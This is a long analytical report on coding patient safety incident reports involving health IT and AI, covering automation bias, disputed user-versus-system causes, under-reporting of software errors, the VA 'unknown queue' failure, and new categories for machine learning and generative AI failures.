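All 14 belong under "not coded" rather than "coded and absent". The last row refers to the study by Ren and colleagues, who sorted device problems into 27 top-level categories. One covers software, including AI systems, but a clinician's misplaced trust is not a device problem.

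The tally is not a systematic review, and some of the researchers may have kept unpublished notes on reliance. Some discussed reliance without coding it. The Swedish study of patient details mentions automation bias as a general tendency, and the analysis of UHC's data describes staff who relied entirely on electronic messages, but neither gives a number of cases.

The tally leaves out one collection because its published categories are incomplete. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory, the state authority's journal, describes 120 sentinel events related to health IT reported to the Joint Commission between January 2010 and June 2013. The three leading categories were the human-computer interface (33%), workflow and communication (24%) and clinical content (23%). Reliance on wrong output could be in the remaining 20% or within the human-computer interface category.

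The published totals therefore don't show whether automation bias is rare or common. Researchers could improve on this by publishing the number of reports given each grade. Suppose a coder grades automation bias as shown in 6 of 200 reports, possible in 34, absent in 20 and not assessable in 140. Automation bias could then have been involved in anywhere from 3% to 90% of the reports. If a paper gave only the figure of 6 in 200, readers could wrongly conclude that the problem was small.

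### Whether one event can show a bias

A bias is a tendency across many decisions, so there is a good argument that nobody can identify it from one event. Studies measure this tendency by counting how often people follow wrong output and how often they resist it. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease care, cites a study in which clinicians accepted wrong computer diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. According to PSQH, analyses of health studies found that clinicians dropped their own correct decisions for wrong advice 6% to 11% of the time. An incident report usually describes only one such failure.

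That failure may also be an occasional result of a sensible habit. Alberdi and colleagues call reliance that fits rational decision-making "normative reliance". For example, a radiologist who uses a sensitive cancer detection tool may become stricter about suspicious areas the tool has not marked, to avoid recalling too many healthy patients. The radiologist may then miss a cancer they would have caught alone, while missing fewer cancers overall. In a report, the missed cancer would look like an omission error.

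Other mistakes with automated tools do not involve trust. In their study of mammography, Alberdi and colleagues found effects that looked like automation bias even though users reported distrusting the tool. They suggest, among other possible causes, that examining false prompts takes time and attention away from the rest of the image, and that a correct prompt surrounded by obviously false ones may seem false too. A radiologist could therefore miss a cancer because of the tool without having relied on it.

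These are strong reasons not to call a clinician biased based on one report, but a report can still document that someone relied on wrong output in a particular case. The Dilantin nurse noticed a conflict and followed what the screen showed, which is true however the nurse behaved on other nights.

It is harder to judge whether the nurse gave the screen too much weight. In the aviation experiments, Skitka and colleagues told participants that the automated aid could be wrong but all the other instruments were completely reliable. Anyone who followed the aid against those instruments clearly gave it too much weight. Hospitals have no source of information that reliable. But in the Dilantin case, staff had verified the handwritten record against the prescriber's order, and a nurse had cosigned it. That is strong contrary evidence, so automation bias is a reasonable description of the decision.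 In the insulin case, the nurse had little contrary evidence at the time beyond surprise at the dose.

A coding form could record these two judgments separately, with one field for whether the clinician relied on wrong or missing output and another for how strong the contrary evidence was. An analyst who disagreed about what counts as bias could then reclassify the cases without rereading every report.

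The distinction also affects what a hospital does next. Alberdi and colleagues warn that designers who blame complacency tend to respond with training, which does not address the other causes. If radiologists miss cancers because false prompts take up their time, telling them to trust the tool less will not reduce the time they lose to those prompts.

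## Deciding between user and system as the cause

A coder who finds that a nurse relied on a wrong display usually still has to record what caused the event, and some schemes accept only one cause. In the longer version of the invented morphine report, the overdose required both a software fault and the nurse's decision to give a dose that looked high. If the coder chooses the fault, an analyst looking for automation bias among the use problems will miss the case, but choosing the nurse leaves the fault out of the statistics that might prompt someone to fix it.

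Coders often decide whether the user or the system caused an event by adopting the reporter's judgment, as the Australian researchers did with the 266 events involving machine learning devices. Manufacturers wrote most of those reports.

### "Use error" in manufacturers' reports

In several of the Australian study's reports, the manufacturer defended the device and blamed the user. One manufacturer wrote that "the incident was a result of user error". In another report, the manufacturer wrote, "The system and software functioned as designed. This was a use error related event." A third report attributed inaccurate scans to possible problems with training or "improper scanning of the patient".

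These statements may well be accurate about the device. But software can work as its designers intended and still lead people into a predictable mistake, and testing whether it works as designed won't reveal that.

In the first of these reports, the manufacturer also denies that the device caused or contributed to the event. Under US reporting rules (*21 C.F.R. Subpart A*), however, a device may have "caused or contributed" to a death or serious injury even if the event resulted from user error. The manufacturer's explanation therefore doesn't support its denial, at least if the event was that serious.

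In two reports, a maker of radiotherapy planning software also wrote that the device worked as designed, but added that "usability improvements will be considered" to prevent similar errors. A single-cause code would not distinguish these two events from those in which the manufacturer only blamed the user. Other manufacturers may have improved their designs without mentioning it in a report.

### Swedish incidents before and after investigation

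In Sweden, manufacturers must investigate incidents that health care professionals report about medical devices or health IT, so the files can contain both the professional's and the manufacturer's explanations of the same event. *Assessing the healthcare quality issues for digital incident reporting in Sweden* (Jabin, Steen and colleagues, 2023) compares these explanations for 37 incidents from June 2019 to June 2021.

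In one incident, a summary in a patient's record went out electronically with another patient's information in it. The initial assessment attributed this to a person, but the investigation traced it to a software problem with message threading, probably meaning how the program linked related messages. Staff who saw only the wrong information could easily have assumed that a colleague had sent it by mistake.

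Attributions changed in both directions:

| Cause according to the reporter | Technical after investigation | Human after investigation | Both | No usable conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (8) | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Technical (28) | 17 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Unclear (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The attribution changed in 15 of the 37 incidents (41%), although the paper describes this as over two thirds. None of the eight incidents first attributed to a person was still attributed only to a person afterwards.

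Most of these changes are not visible in the totals, because human causes rose only from 8 to 10 and technical causes fell from 28 to 24. Among the 31 incidents with a single cause both times, the two explanations matched in 17, fewer than the 20 or so expected by chance.

The manufacturer's explanation may be wrong, because manufacturers have an interest in blaming users. That interest can't explain the seven cases in which they found a technical cause after the reporter had blamed a person, but it may have influenced some of the eight in which they blamed a person after the reporter had described a technical problem. Reporters can also be wrong about software. In five incidents they described wrong or missing output, but the manufacturer concluded that someone had entered or retrieved information incorrectly, or not at all.

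A technician's mistake in setting up software also counts as a human cause, so the human total may include errors by people who never used the system to treat a patient. After investigation, 11 incidents were found to involve system configuration, and the researchers attributed seven of these to technical factors, three to human factors and one to both.

### How a few codes change the harm ratio

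Recoding the Swedish incidents also changed which kind of problem looked more likely to harm patients. Based on the reporters' accounts, 2 of 8 incidents with human causes (25%) harmed a patient, compared with 9 of 28 with technical causes (32%). After investigation, the figures were 5 of 10 (50%) and 8 of 24 (33%), counting the one incident with both causes in each group.

Part of the increase came from two incidents that moved to the human group and changed from no noticeable consequence to harm. Jabin and colleagues conclude that human factors caused more harm, but advise caution because the sample is small.

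The same thing can happen in a larger collection. Suppose that researchers have 100 events, of which 20 are use problems and 80 are technical problems, and that eight events in each group harmed a patient. The ratio is 4, close to the relative risk of 4.2 for machine learning devices. A second coder then changes four of the 100 codes:

| Codes changed | Use problems with harm | Technical problems with harm | Ratio |
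|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 20 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 4.0 |
| Four harmful use problems become technical | 4 of 16 (25%) | 12 of 84 (14%) | 1.75 |
| Four harmless use problems become technical | 8 of 16 (50%) | 8 of 84 (10%) | 5.25 |
| Four harmful technical problems become use problems | 12 of 24 (50%) | 4 of 76 (5%) | 9.5 |

Nothing about the patients has changed, yet the ratio can be anywhere from under 2 to over 9.

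Coders may be especially likely to make the change in the last row. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, gave 212 people three fictitious incidents and the findings of an investigation into each. They kept the events and contributing factors the same but varied whether the patient had little or no harm, suffered severe harm or died. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated staff responsibility at an average of 2.99 when there was little or no harm and 3.25 when the patient died.

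Patient safety experts held staff less responsible than other participants did, but the patient's outcome still seemed to influence them. Ten of the 41 experts chose a punitive recommendation when the patient died, compared with six when there was little or no harm.

A quarter of a point is a small difference, and the participants were recruited through social media and rated responsibility rather than coding reports. But if knowing the outcome leads coders to classify even a few borderline harmful events as use problems, the ratio could rise considerably. This may have inflated the figures from England and the United States, in addition to any effect of selective reporting.

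### Blame in the narratives

Reporters often blame someone before a coder sees the report. *Nature of Blame in Patient Safety Incident Reports* (Cooper, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed 2,148 primary care reports from England and Wales, on all kinds of incidents. It counted blame whenever the reporter judged in the free text that a person was at fault, and found it in 45% of the reports. In 36%, the reporter blamed someone else. Only 28 reporters (1%) blamed themselves.

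A clinician is the best source on why they trusted a screen, but these figures suggest that few reports contain a clinician's account of their own mistake. A colleague who writes "the nurse failed to check the dose" may be right about what happened without knowing what the nurse saw. The reporter's purpose may also affect what they include. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of practice in the English health service, reports that many mental health staff in focus groups thought the main role of incident reports was to assign blame. Fear of blame also discourages some staff from reporting at all.

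Reporters blamed others less often when the main contributing factor was equipment (8 of 35 reports) than when it was staff (203 of 351). They may stop looking for a person to blame once they find an equipment fault, or may not look for an equipment fault once they have blamed someone.

A report that blames nobody can also leave out automation bias. In one such example from Cooper and colleagues, a computer printed directions to take half a tablet of amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug, a day, although the prescription was for one and a half. The patient's computer record showed the correct dose. The published text doesn't mention whether anyone saw the record and still followed the printout.

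Blame did not rise steadily with harm in this study, unlike in the experiment by Lea and colleagues. Reporters blamed others in 54% of reports of no harm and 42% of reports of mild harm. But the incidents differed in more than harm. Pressure ulcers, for example, are a form of harm but rarely led to blame. The experiment kept the events the same, so it is better evidence of how knowing the outcome affects judgment.

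### Clinicians and technologists

Professional background also affects which causes people identify. In *Perceptual Gaps Between Clinicians and Technologists on Health Information Technology-Related Errors*, Ndabu, Mulgund and colleagues (2021) asked five clinicians and six technologists to explain the same 12 errors, and let them choose several causes for each.

Technologists mostly identified causes in software and its development, while clinicians more often pointed to people, working processes and the circumstances of care, so the two groups did not simply blame each other. This is consistent with the high share of use problems in Pennsylvania's reports, which come from clinical staff, and the low share in reports from England's IT safety team. However, technologists who proposed technical solutions often added that the doctor should double-check.

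In one error, someone copied notes into the wrong patient's chart. Clinicians mentioned heavy patient loads, nurse handovers and patients with the same name. Technologists mentioned the lack of a notification, a poor interface and insufficient training. The technologists preferred to allow only one open chart at a time, but clinicians wanted to keep several open so they could move quickly between patients.

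This was a pilot study with 11 participants, mostly trained in one part of the United States, so the size of the difference is uncertain. It is still a reason not to rely on two coders from the same profession, who could agree closely because they overlook the same causes.

### The duplicate order

Jabin's 2026 paper on the limits of classification argues that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of coder. In its main example, the interface design and the constraints of the work allow a physician to enter the same drug order twice. Someone notices the duplicate and corrects it before it causes harm. Depending on the scheme, a coder could classify this as a medication error, a user's entry mistake, a workflow issue or a software design problem.

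Each of these codes describes part of the event, but none describes how the parts combined. Many schemes favor the physician's action because it is the easiest part to observe. According to Jabin, repeated use of such categories makes "use error" seem like a normal explanation even if no coder intends to blame anyone. A hospital that sees many use errors may then retrain its physicians and leave the interface unchanged. If other wards have the same interface, their duplicate orders may appear in the database as separate mistakes by different people.

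Jabin argues that adding categories would not solve this, because every classification has to divide an event into parts that coders can compare. Using a language model to assign the codes would only apply the same divisions faster. Jabin illustrates the argument with an example but does not test how coders behave, and accepts that classification remains indispensable.

Its criticism of single-cause codes is convincing, but designers of a coding scheme can allow more than one cause. Two codes, one for the repeated entry and one for the interface, would at least preserve both parts of the event. They would not show that the interface made the repeated entry more likely, so the coder would have to record that separately. They also would not show whether the physician was relying on the software to reject a duplicate, in which case this could be an omission error.

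### Whether "automation bias" blames the clinician

The term "automation bias" places the problem in a person's judgment, so it can have the same effect as "use error". *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes both commission and omission errors as implying an "inappropriate kind of transfer of responsibility" from the psychologist's judgment to the algorithm, which would mean that the psychologist has given up a duty.

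The term "automation bias" may also explain less than it seems to. *Human factors and folk models* criticizes the related idea of automation-induced complacency for replacing one label with another and being impossible to disprove. A careless reviewer could misuse automation bias in the same way, inferring it because a nurse followed incorrect information on a screen and then citing it as the reason the nurse did so. The four questions for coders reduce this risk because they require separate evidence of the nurse's reason and allow the answer "absent".

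Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, warn that clinicians could bear the liability for systems they neither control nor fully understand. In their example, a program recommends insulin, and the clinician doesn't know that the program is less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. If the recommendation is wrong, the clinician is usually easier to sue than the developer, partly because defects in such software are hard to prove.

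However, Lawton and colleagues treat automation bias as a known difficulty of overseeing a machine, and therefore as a reason not to hold the clinician solely liable. If people predictably give too much weight to a certain kind of output, designers can anticipate it. Reviewers could then use a code for automation bias to identify the screens that most need changing.

Some research supports this use of the term. A systematic review of 74 studies, summarized in Ethical Psychology (2026), found that design factors could reduce automation bias. These included where advice appears on the screen, whether it comes with an updated confidence level, and whether the software provides information instead of a recommendation. *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, by Kostick-Quenet and Gerke, calls for interface features that encourage users to think more critically.

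The review also lists training and an emphasis on users' accountability among the factors that help, so design is not the only thing that matters. But a coder can apply the term "automation bias" to a decision without judging whether the clinician was at fault. A hospital that wants to prevent the next case also needs to know what the software displayed and how much time the clinician had to check it.

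### Coding both causes

The simplest improvement is to allow several codes in one report. Magrabi's classification already allows this, but reporting software may not. According to Jabin and colleagues, staff using the Swedish systems had to file a second report to select a second category. Busy staff may not do this, and when they do, one event looks like two.

Analysts should then publish separate totals for events with only a use problem, only a technical problem, or both. If four of the eight harmful use problems in the 100 hypothetical events also involved a software fault, harm would have occurred in 4 of the 16 events with only a use problem, 8 of the 80 with only a technical problem, and all 4 with both. Readers could then see that half of the harmful events attributed to users also involved a software fault.

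The form also needs separate fields for the trigger and the contributing factors. The trigger should be the first thing that went wrong, because the order of events is usually easier to establish than their importance. For example, in one of the errors that Ndabu and colleagues used, a nurse was supposed to enter a prescription for 21 doses of an antibiotic but left a default amount unchanged, and the patient received 30. Both groups of experts identified the interface and the clinical staff as causes, so a single code would have discarded half of each group's answer.

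| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The default amount did not match the prescription |
| User's action | The nurse left the default unchanged |
| Reliance on the software | Not stated |
| Contributing factors | Interface design; workload and training not stated |
| Source of the explanation | Published summary |

The last field exists because an explanation can change. If a manufacturer attributes an event to use error, the coder should record that as the manufacturer's view and keep the original reporter's explanation beside it. The coder should add the findings of any later investigation as a new entry and keep both earlier explanations.

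Where possible, coders should assign causes before they learn whether the patient was harmed. Lea and colleagues suggest testing this kind of blinding in investigations. One person could remove the outcome from each narrative, and another could code the harm separately. This won't always work, because the patient's need for resuscitation may be the only evidence of an overdose in the report. In those cases, one coder with clinical experience and one with technical experience could classify the event independently, and the analyst could publish how often they disagreed about the cause.

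## Estimating what the reports leave out

Coders can grade only the events that someone reported. Before an error involving software reaches a database in recognizable form, someone has to notice it, link it to the software and file a report. The expected number of such reports is:

reports = errors × chance of noticing × chance of linking × chance of filing

Each chance applies only to the errors that got through the step before. Suppose that clinicians in one hospital group make 1,000 commission errors and 1,000 omission errors in a year, with these invented chances:

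| Step | Commission errors | Omission errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors made | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Someone notices | 500 (chance 0.5) | 100 (chance 0.1) |
| Someone links the event to the software | 250 (chance 0.5) | 20 (chance 0.2) |
| Someone files a report | 25 (chance 0.1) | 2 (chance 0.1) |

In the reports, commission errors would appear about 12 times as common as omission errors, although the true numbers are equal. Staff in this example are equally willing to report both kinds. The whole difference arises before anyone opens the form, so a campaign that doubled the chance of filing would raise the totals to 50 and 4 but leave the ratio unchanged. At the original average of two omission reports a year, the group would receive none in about one year in seven.

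An analyst could try to estimate the number of errors by dividing the number of reports by the chance that an error is both noticed and reported. But if the chance that staff notice an omission error is 0.05 instead of 0.1, the same two reports imply 2,000 errors instead of 1,000, and the analyst couldn't tell from the reports which figure was right.

Staff may still report some of the unlinked errors as ordinary wrong doses. If one in ten linked reports included the clinician's reason for relying on the software, a coder could grade automation bias as "shown" in only two or three of the 2,000 cases.

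### When nothing appears on the screen

A commission error may leave the wrong dose on the screen, where a colleague can compare it with the chart. An omission error often leaves no such trace, because the screen looks the same when an alert fails as when no alert is needed.

Pagers can fail in the same way. The newsletter that published the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority's *Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events* (2025) also describes a nurse who relied on a pager for alarms from telemetry, the remote monitoring of patients' heart rhythms. At about 10 p.m., she reported that the pager was not receiving alarms for a patient with an irregular rhythm, although it had worked at 7 p.m. She sent a test page, which did not arrive, and found that none of the other nurses' pagers on her unit worked either. She assigned a nurse to watch all the patients on the monitor and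 checked with the nursing supervisor. The outage affected the whole hospital, but no other unit had noticed it. Engineers restarted the system, and the alarms were working again by 12:30 a.m.

The published account contains no mention of harm and no description of how closely nurses on the other units were watching their patients, so it documents a hazard rather than an omission error. Still, the pagers could have been silent for up to five and a half hours. The nurse probably discovered the fault because she had a patient whose heart rhythm should have set off alarms, whereas a quiet pager on a Sunday night is normal on a unit with stable patients.

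Alerts in electronic records can also stop unnoticed. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016) describes an alert at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston that reminded clinicians to check thyroid function in patients taking amiodarone. It stopped working when an internal identifier for the drug changed in another system. An alert for lead screening in children stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule. In a survey for the same study, 93% of chief medical information officers had seen at least one decision support malfunction, according to Miliard, in *Clinical decision support malfunctions are widespread and persistent, AMIA says*. That figure covers malfunctions of any kind, including those that produce unnecessary alerts, which clinicians can see. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*,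 found both unnecessary and missing alerts among only nine cases.

Thyroid damage from amiodarone can take months to appear, and a different doctor may diagnose it. To report the problem, that doctor would have to suspect that an alert should have appeared on a colleague's screen long before. Even then, the colleague might have forgotten the thyroid test without relying on an alert to remind them.

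### Orders that went nowhere

A much larger failure was discovered at the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), whose medical center in Spokane, Washington, switched to a new electronic record made by Cerner, now part of Oracle, in October 2020. *The New Electronic Health Record’s Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022), a report by the Department of Veterans Affairs' Inspector General, describes it. Clinicians ordering a follow-up appointment, for example, had to choose a location from a drop-down list that included some locations the software could not match to that kind of order. If a clinician chose one of these, the software accepted the order as though it had gone through, but sent it to an "unknown queue" that clinicians could not see. By June 2021 the queue had received more than 11,000 orders, 77% of them for radiology.

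Four days after the switch, a radiology technician reported lost orders because patients had asked about appointments that nobody had scheduled. The next day, the company's service desk found more than 2,000 lost orders. But patients can ask about missing care only if they know to expect it. One patient with uncontrolled diabetes did not get a pharmacist appointment until 14 months later, after someone entered a new order. Another, who was at risk of suicide, never got a follow-up appointment and later called a crisis line and needed psychiatric hospital care.

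VHA's reviewers assessed 1,286 events and concluded that the queue had harmed patients in 149 of them. They rated the harm as major in two cases, moderate in 52 and minor in 95, where "minor" meant no injury and no additional care. They also rated the fault "very difficult to detect". Oracle Cerner added an alert for clinicians in February 2022, but the Inspector General still found 522 orders in the queue that June.

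Most of the clinicians who placed these orders probably had good reason to believe the orders had gone through. The VA's old system warned clinicians about invalid orders and would not let them sign, so acceptance had been good evidence that an order was valid. Automation bias is a fair description only if a clinician had evidence of a problem, such as a result that never arrived, and still assumed the order was in progress. The department's deputy secretary, however, wrote that the main reason an order might go unfulfilled was human error, such as a data entry mistake. The Inspector General replied that the evidence did not support this.

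### How much hospitals miss

Researchers can measure under-reporting by looking for errors themselves and then checking which ones staff had reported. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2015), in *What are incident reports telling us?*, audited 3,291 patient records at two teaching hospitals in Sydney and found 12,567 prescribing errors. They classified 539 of these as clinically important, meaning likely to harm the patient. The records contained evidence that staff had detected 118 of the 539 (22%). Staff had reported seven, about one in 17 of those they detected.

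Staff may notice errors even less often when software contributes to them. *The safety of electronic prescribing* (2013), an audit of 629 admissions at two Sydney hospitals, found 493 prescribing errors related to the software, such as choosing the wrong item from a menu. Only 66 of them (13.4%) showed signs that anyone had detected them before the audit. If staff reported detected errors at the rate that Westbrook and colleagues found, 1,000 software-related errors would lead to about eight reports, not all of which would mention the software. This estimate is rough because it combines samples with different mixes of severity.

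Incident reports also leave out the errors that software prevented. The same audit estimated that the two prescribing systems prevented 220 errors per 100 admissions and created 78.

Record reviews in other countries have also found far more events than staff reported. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, compared 498 adverse events from 14 Dutch hospitals with staff incident reports, patients' complaints and legal claims. In the United States, the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services traced 266 events that had harmed patients on Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people. The Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* summarizes the results, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital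 surveillance systems* gives more of the figures.

| Events that reviewers found | Number | Number the hospitals had on file |
|---|---|---|
| All prescribing errors, Sydney | 12,567 | About 15 (0.1%) |
| Clinically important prescribing errors, Sydney | 539 | 7 (1.3%) |
| Drug administrations with at least one error, Sydney | 2,043 | 0 |
| Adverse events, Netherlands | 498 | 10 (2.0%) in staff reports |
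| Harm to Medicare patients, United States | 266 | 94 (35%) in any surveillance system |

The American hospitals look much better partly because the Inspector General counted any kind of surveillance. Medical record reviews flagged 54% of the 94 events and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%, so the 35% does not measure how often staff wrote reports. The 35% is also a minimum, because the status of another 16% was unclear. An earlier report by the same office, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, covered only incident reporting systems and estimated that they captured 14% of harm events.

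Staff at the Dutch hospitals had filed 353 reports about the patients in the sample, but only 12 matched an adverse event that the reviewers had found. According to Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues, health care professionals often report departures from procedure instead. A large database can therefore contain few of the events that injured patients.

### Why events go unreported

Many events go unreported because staff do not think they need to be reported. In the US study, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events harmful, and another 18% were events that the hospital did not normally record. Severe events were no more likely to be reported than events that caused temporary harm, so analysts can't assume that the database contains the worst cases.

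Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, interviewed 25 clinicians and support staff at three Sydney hospitals about errors related to electronic records. Front-line clinicians detected most of these errors, but some participants said that nurses found them hard to detect because they had to work out what the prescriber had intended. A nurse has little reason to question an incorrect dose if it looks plausible.

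Clinicians who recognized a software problem often told the hospital's informatics team directly. This is reasonable because the team can investigate the problem and may be able to fix it, but the event may then never enter the incident database. An analyst studying software problems should also ask for the team's records.

Changing the form can help staff link an event to software. In 2016, a health organization in western Canada added the question "Was a computer system involved in this event?" *Characterization of Safety Events Involving Technology in Primary and Community Care* examined the 104 reports from community settings in which staff answered yes over two years. In the only one rated as severe harm, an emergency department sent a patient home without treatment because its staff had not seen critical laboratory results in the community clinic's record. The report did not include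 what happened to the patient. The study suggests that the word "computer" may have led staff to leave out events involving other technology.

Fear of blame probably affects reports of automation bias more than reports of a broken printer, because a clinician who trusted a wrong screen has the most to lose by describing that decision. Dana Siegal, who has studied malpractice claims involving electronic records, said in Health Data Management's *Health IT mistakes can hurt patient safety* that people are "very reticent to come forward" about their errors. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* lists blame among the top patient safety concerns of 2026, and the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Authority warns that events involving AI may also be underdetected.

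### Claims, logs, charts and test orders

Malpractice claims start with patients or their families, so they can include events that no clinician recognized. In *Identifying Electronic Health Record Contributions to Diagnostic Error in Ambulatory Settings*, Krevat, Samuel and colleagues (2023) reviewed US claims about outpatient diagnosis in which an insurer's coders had listed the electronic record as a factor. Physicians confirmed that 199 of the claims concerned diagnosis. Of these, they judged the record a potential contributor in 122 and could not tell in another 33. Of the 122 claims, 87 involved a missed or delayed diagnosis, which often surfaces too late for anyone to file an incident report.

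A legal file may also contain the clinician's sworn account of what they saw and believed. But a defendant has reasons to give a favorable account, and Krevat and colleagues had only summaries of the claims. Near misses and most injuries don't lead to lawsuits. Patients in the Dutch sample had filed only three legal claims on any subject.

In *Electronic health record–related events in medical malpractice claims*, Graber, Siegal and colleagues (2015) studied 248 claims and concluded that the likelihood of harm seemed to depend more on the patient's situation than on the type of error. Claims are a poor sample for testing this because nearly all of them allege harm. But if the conclusion is right, use problems may have looked so dangerous in the English and US data partly because of which patients they affected. *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* reports that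 about two thirds of claims related to electronic records involve user factors and 40–60% involve system factors, so some must involve both.

System logs can supply the denominator that incident reports lack. A hospital could count the orders in which the software proposed a particular wrong default and how often prescribers changed it. Sittig, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Current challenges in health information technology–related patient safety*, mention the retract-and-reorder tool, which searches the logs for orders that clinicians enter for one patient, quickly cancel and re-enter for another. This pattern is a good sign that the clinician chose the wrong patient at first. However, the tool finds only errors that clinicians catch themselves, so it misses cases in which the clinician still trusts the screen and does not cancel the order.

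Logs are also less useful for missing alerts, because software does not normally record alerts it fails to produce. An analyst would have to know how many alerts to expect and notice that the number had fallen. The VA's queue listed failed orders, but staff did not know to look for it until they received a complaint.

Chart review can produce a rate, as the Sydney audits did, but the result depends heavily on the choice of method. Kinlay and colleagues cite estimates that 1.2% to 34.8% of errors are related to the software. The highest figure matches *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates*, which counted 358 software-related errors among 1,029 prescribing errors after two systems went live. However, charts take a long time to review and seldom record what was on the screen when a clinician made a decision.

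Test orders can reveal a missing alert before it harms anyone, as in the study that re-entered reported errors at 16 sites. Routine testing can also reveal faults, as when a project team in Kinlay's study found, while building a new cancer module, that chemotherapy prescriptions did not display all the necessary parts of the order. Tests like these can't show how often clinicians had relied on the faulty display.

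Combining staff and patient reports to estimate the total number of events can give a figure that is far too low. The method multiplies the number of events staff reported by the number patients reported, then divides by the number both reported. It assumes that the two groups report independently. In the Dutch study, staff reported ten adverse events and patients reported nine, with one in common, which gives an estimate of 90, but the reviewers found 498.

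The two lists share only one event, so chance could explain the gap. The method also fails when some events are hard for anyone to notice, because those events are missing from both lists and do not affect the overlap. Omission errors are likely among them.

### Conclusions that survive under-reporting

One verified report is enough to establish that a type of failure exists. The pager report showed that every telemetry pager in a hospital could go silent without staff noticing, however many similar outages went unreported. Reports need to be verified because reporters sometimes mistake a wrong entry for a software fault, as the Swedish investigations found. The number of distinct, verified events is also a minimum for the number that occurred. A lack of reports does not show that a failure never happens, particularly if it involves a missing alert.

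We can't estimate error rates from incident reports, because the number of reports also depends on the chances that an error is noticed and reported, which we can't learn from the reports. For this reason, Sittig and colleagues call incident data an unreliable basis for estimating frequency. Trends are also unreliable unless those chances stay constant. If the hypothetical hospital group halved its omission errors to 500 while training tripled the chance of noticing one to 0.3, the expected number of reports would rise from two to three.

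Ranking hospitals for safety by their number of incident reports can even put them in the wrong order. In Westbrook's study, the hospital with more reports had the lower rate of errors at audit. Ranking types of error within a single hospital has the same weakness, since staff may notice one type far more often than another.

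## Extending the classification to machine learning and generative AI

When Magrabi and colleagues built their classification, most health software gave the same output for the same input. Coders can still use it for many AI failures, such as a program misreading a scan. But they can't use it to record that the output looked convincing, that a second run would have produced a different output, that the tool had been getting worse for months, or that nobody on the ward knew they were using AI.

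### What the older schemes miss

A label with no dose on it is an example of wrong output in Magrabi's classification, and a nurse can see at once that something is missing. Mistakes by language models are harder to spot because their text is fluent, plausible in context and often indistinguishable from an expert's, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out. It cites an evaluation in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from AI-generated clinical notes. They found hallucinations, meaning statements with no basis in the original data, in 1.47% of the sentences and considered 44% of these significant. If hallucinations occurred independently at that rate, about a third of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one.

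*Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* describes 19 hallucinations in AI-drafted summaries at a Japanese hospital. Twelve presented outdated information, such as an early assessment score, as current. A therapist who checked the score against the chart might find it there and be reassured. Six others were fabrications, such as illnesses the patient did not have.

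Events are harder to investigate when the software's output varies between runs. The VA's investigators tried to reproduce an event with test patients. This works well if the software behaves the same way each time, which generative AI may not do. In tests by The Washington Post, the consumer service ChatGPT Health gave inconsistent assessments of personal health data, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* (2026).

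Suppose a tool that drafts notes leaves out a patient's allergy in one of every 20 runs. A hospital that replays the same recording ten times has a 60% chance of getting ten correct notes, and might conclude that the physician deleted the allergy. It would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. The original draft, if someone saved it, is much better evidence of whether the tool or the physician left out the allergy.

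A tool's performance can also drift, becoming less accurate over time. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a risk model used across the Veterans Health Administration that produced more and more false positives, and an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates. Magrabi's classification covers problems that arise during updates, but a tool can get worse without an update if the patients or the incoming data change. When a tool declines this way, each incident report describes one wrong result. Jabin argues that classifications generally reduce such a process to a snapshot of the moment when someone noticed a problem.

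Drift also makes it harder to judge whether a clinician trusted a tool too much. A physician who learned in the first year that a tool was nearly always right may still rely on that experience in the third year. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on whether anyone told the physician that the tool had become less accurate.

Finally, patients and frontline staff may not know when AI is influencing care, as Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI evaluation at Duke Health, said at an event on AI and safety reporting covered by Healthcare Innovation. They can still give the AI's output too much weight, for example if they think a colleague wrote it. But they will not mention AI in a report, and they will not be able to tell a reviewer whether they trusted it.

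### Three added categories for machine learning

The Australian researchers who analyzed 266 MAUDE events involving machine learning devices added three categories to Magrabi's classification:

| Category | What it covers | Events | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated use | Using a device for an unsuitable purpose or contrary to its instructions | 7 | A user gave the insulin that dosing software recommended, but not the carbohydrate that was part of the same plan |
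| Errors in task execution | Mistakes in operating the device | 11 | A physician mistakenly added an area outside the tumor to a radiotherapy plan, and the patient's skin was burned |
| Algorithm errors | Wrong results from processing the data | 25 | Software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries missed a serious problem that a second analysis found |

The researchers also recorded the stage of the interaction between user and device at which each problem arose, from the user's settings through data capture and processing to the display of results. This helps an analyst tell whether an error came from the algorithm or from poor input, such as a blurred image.

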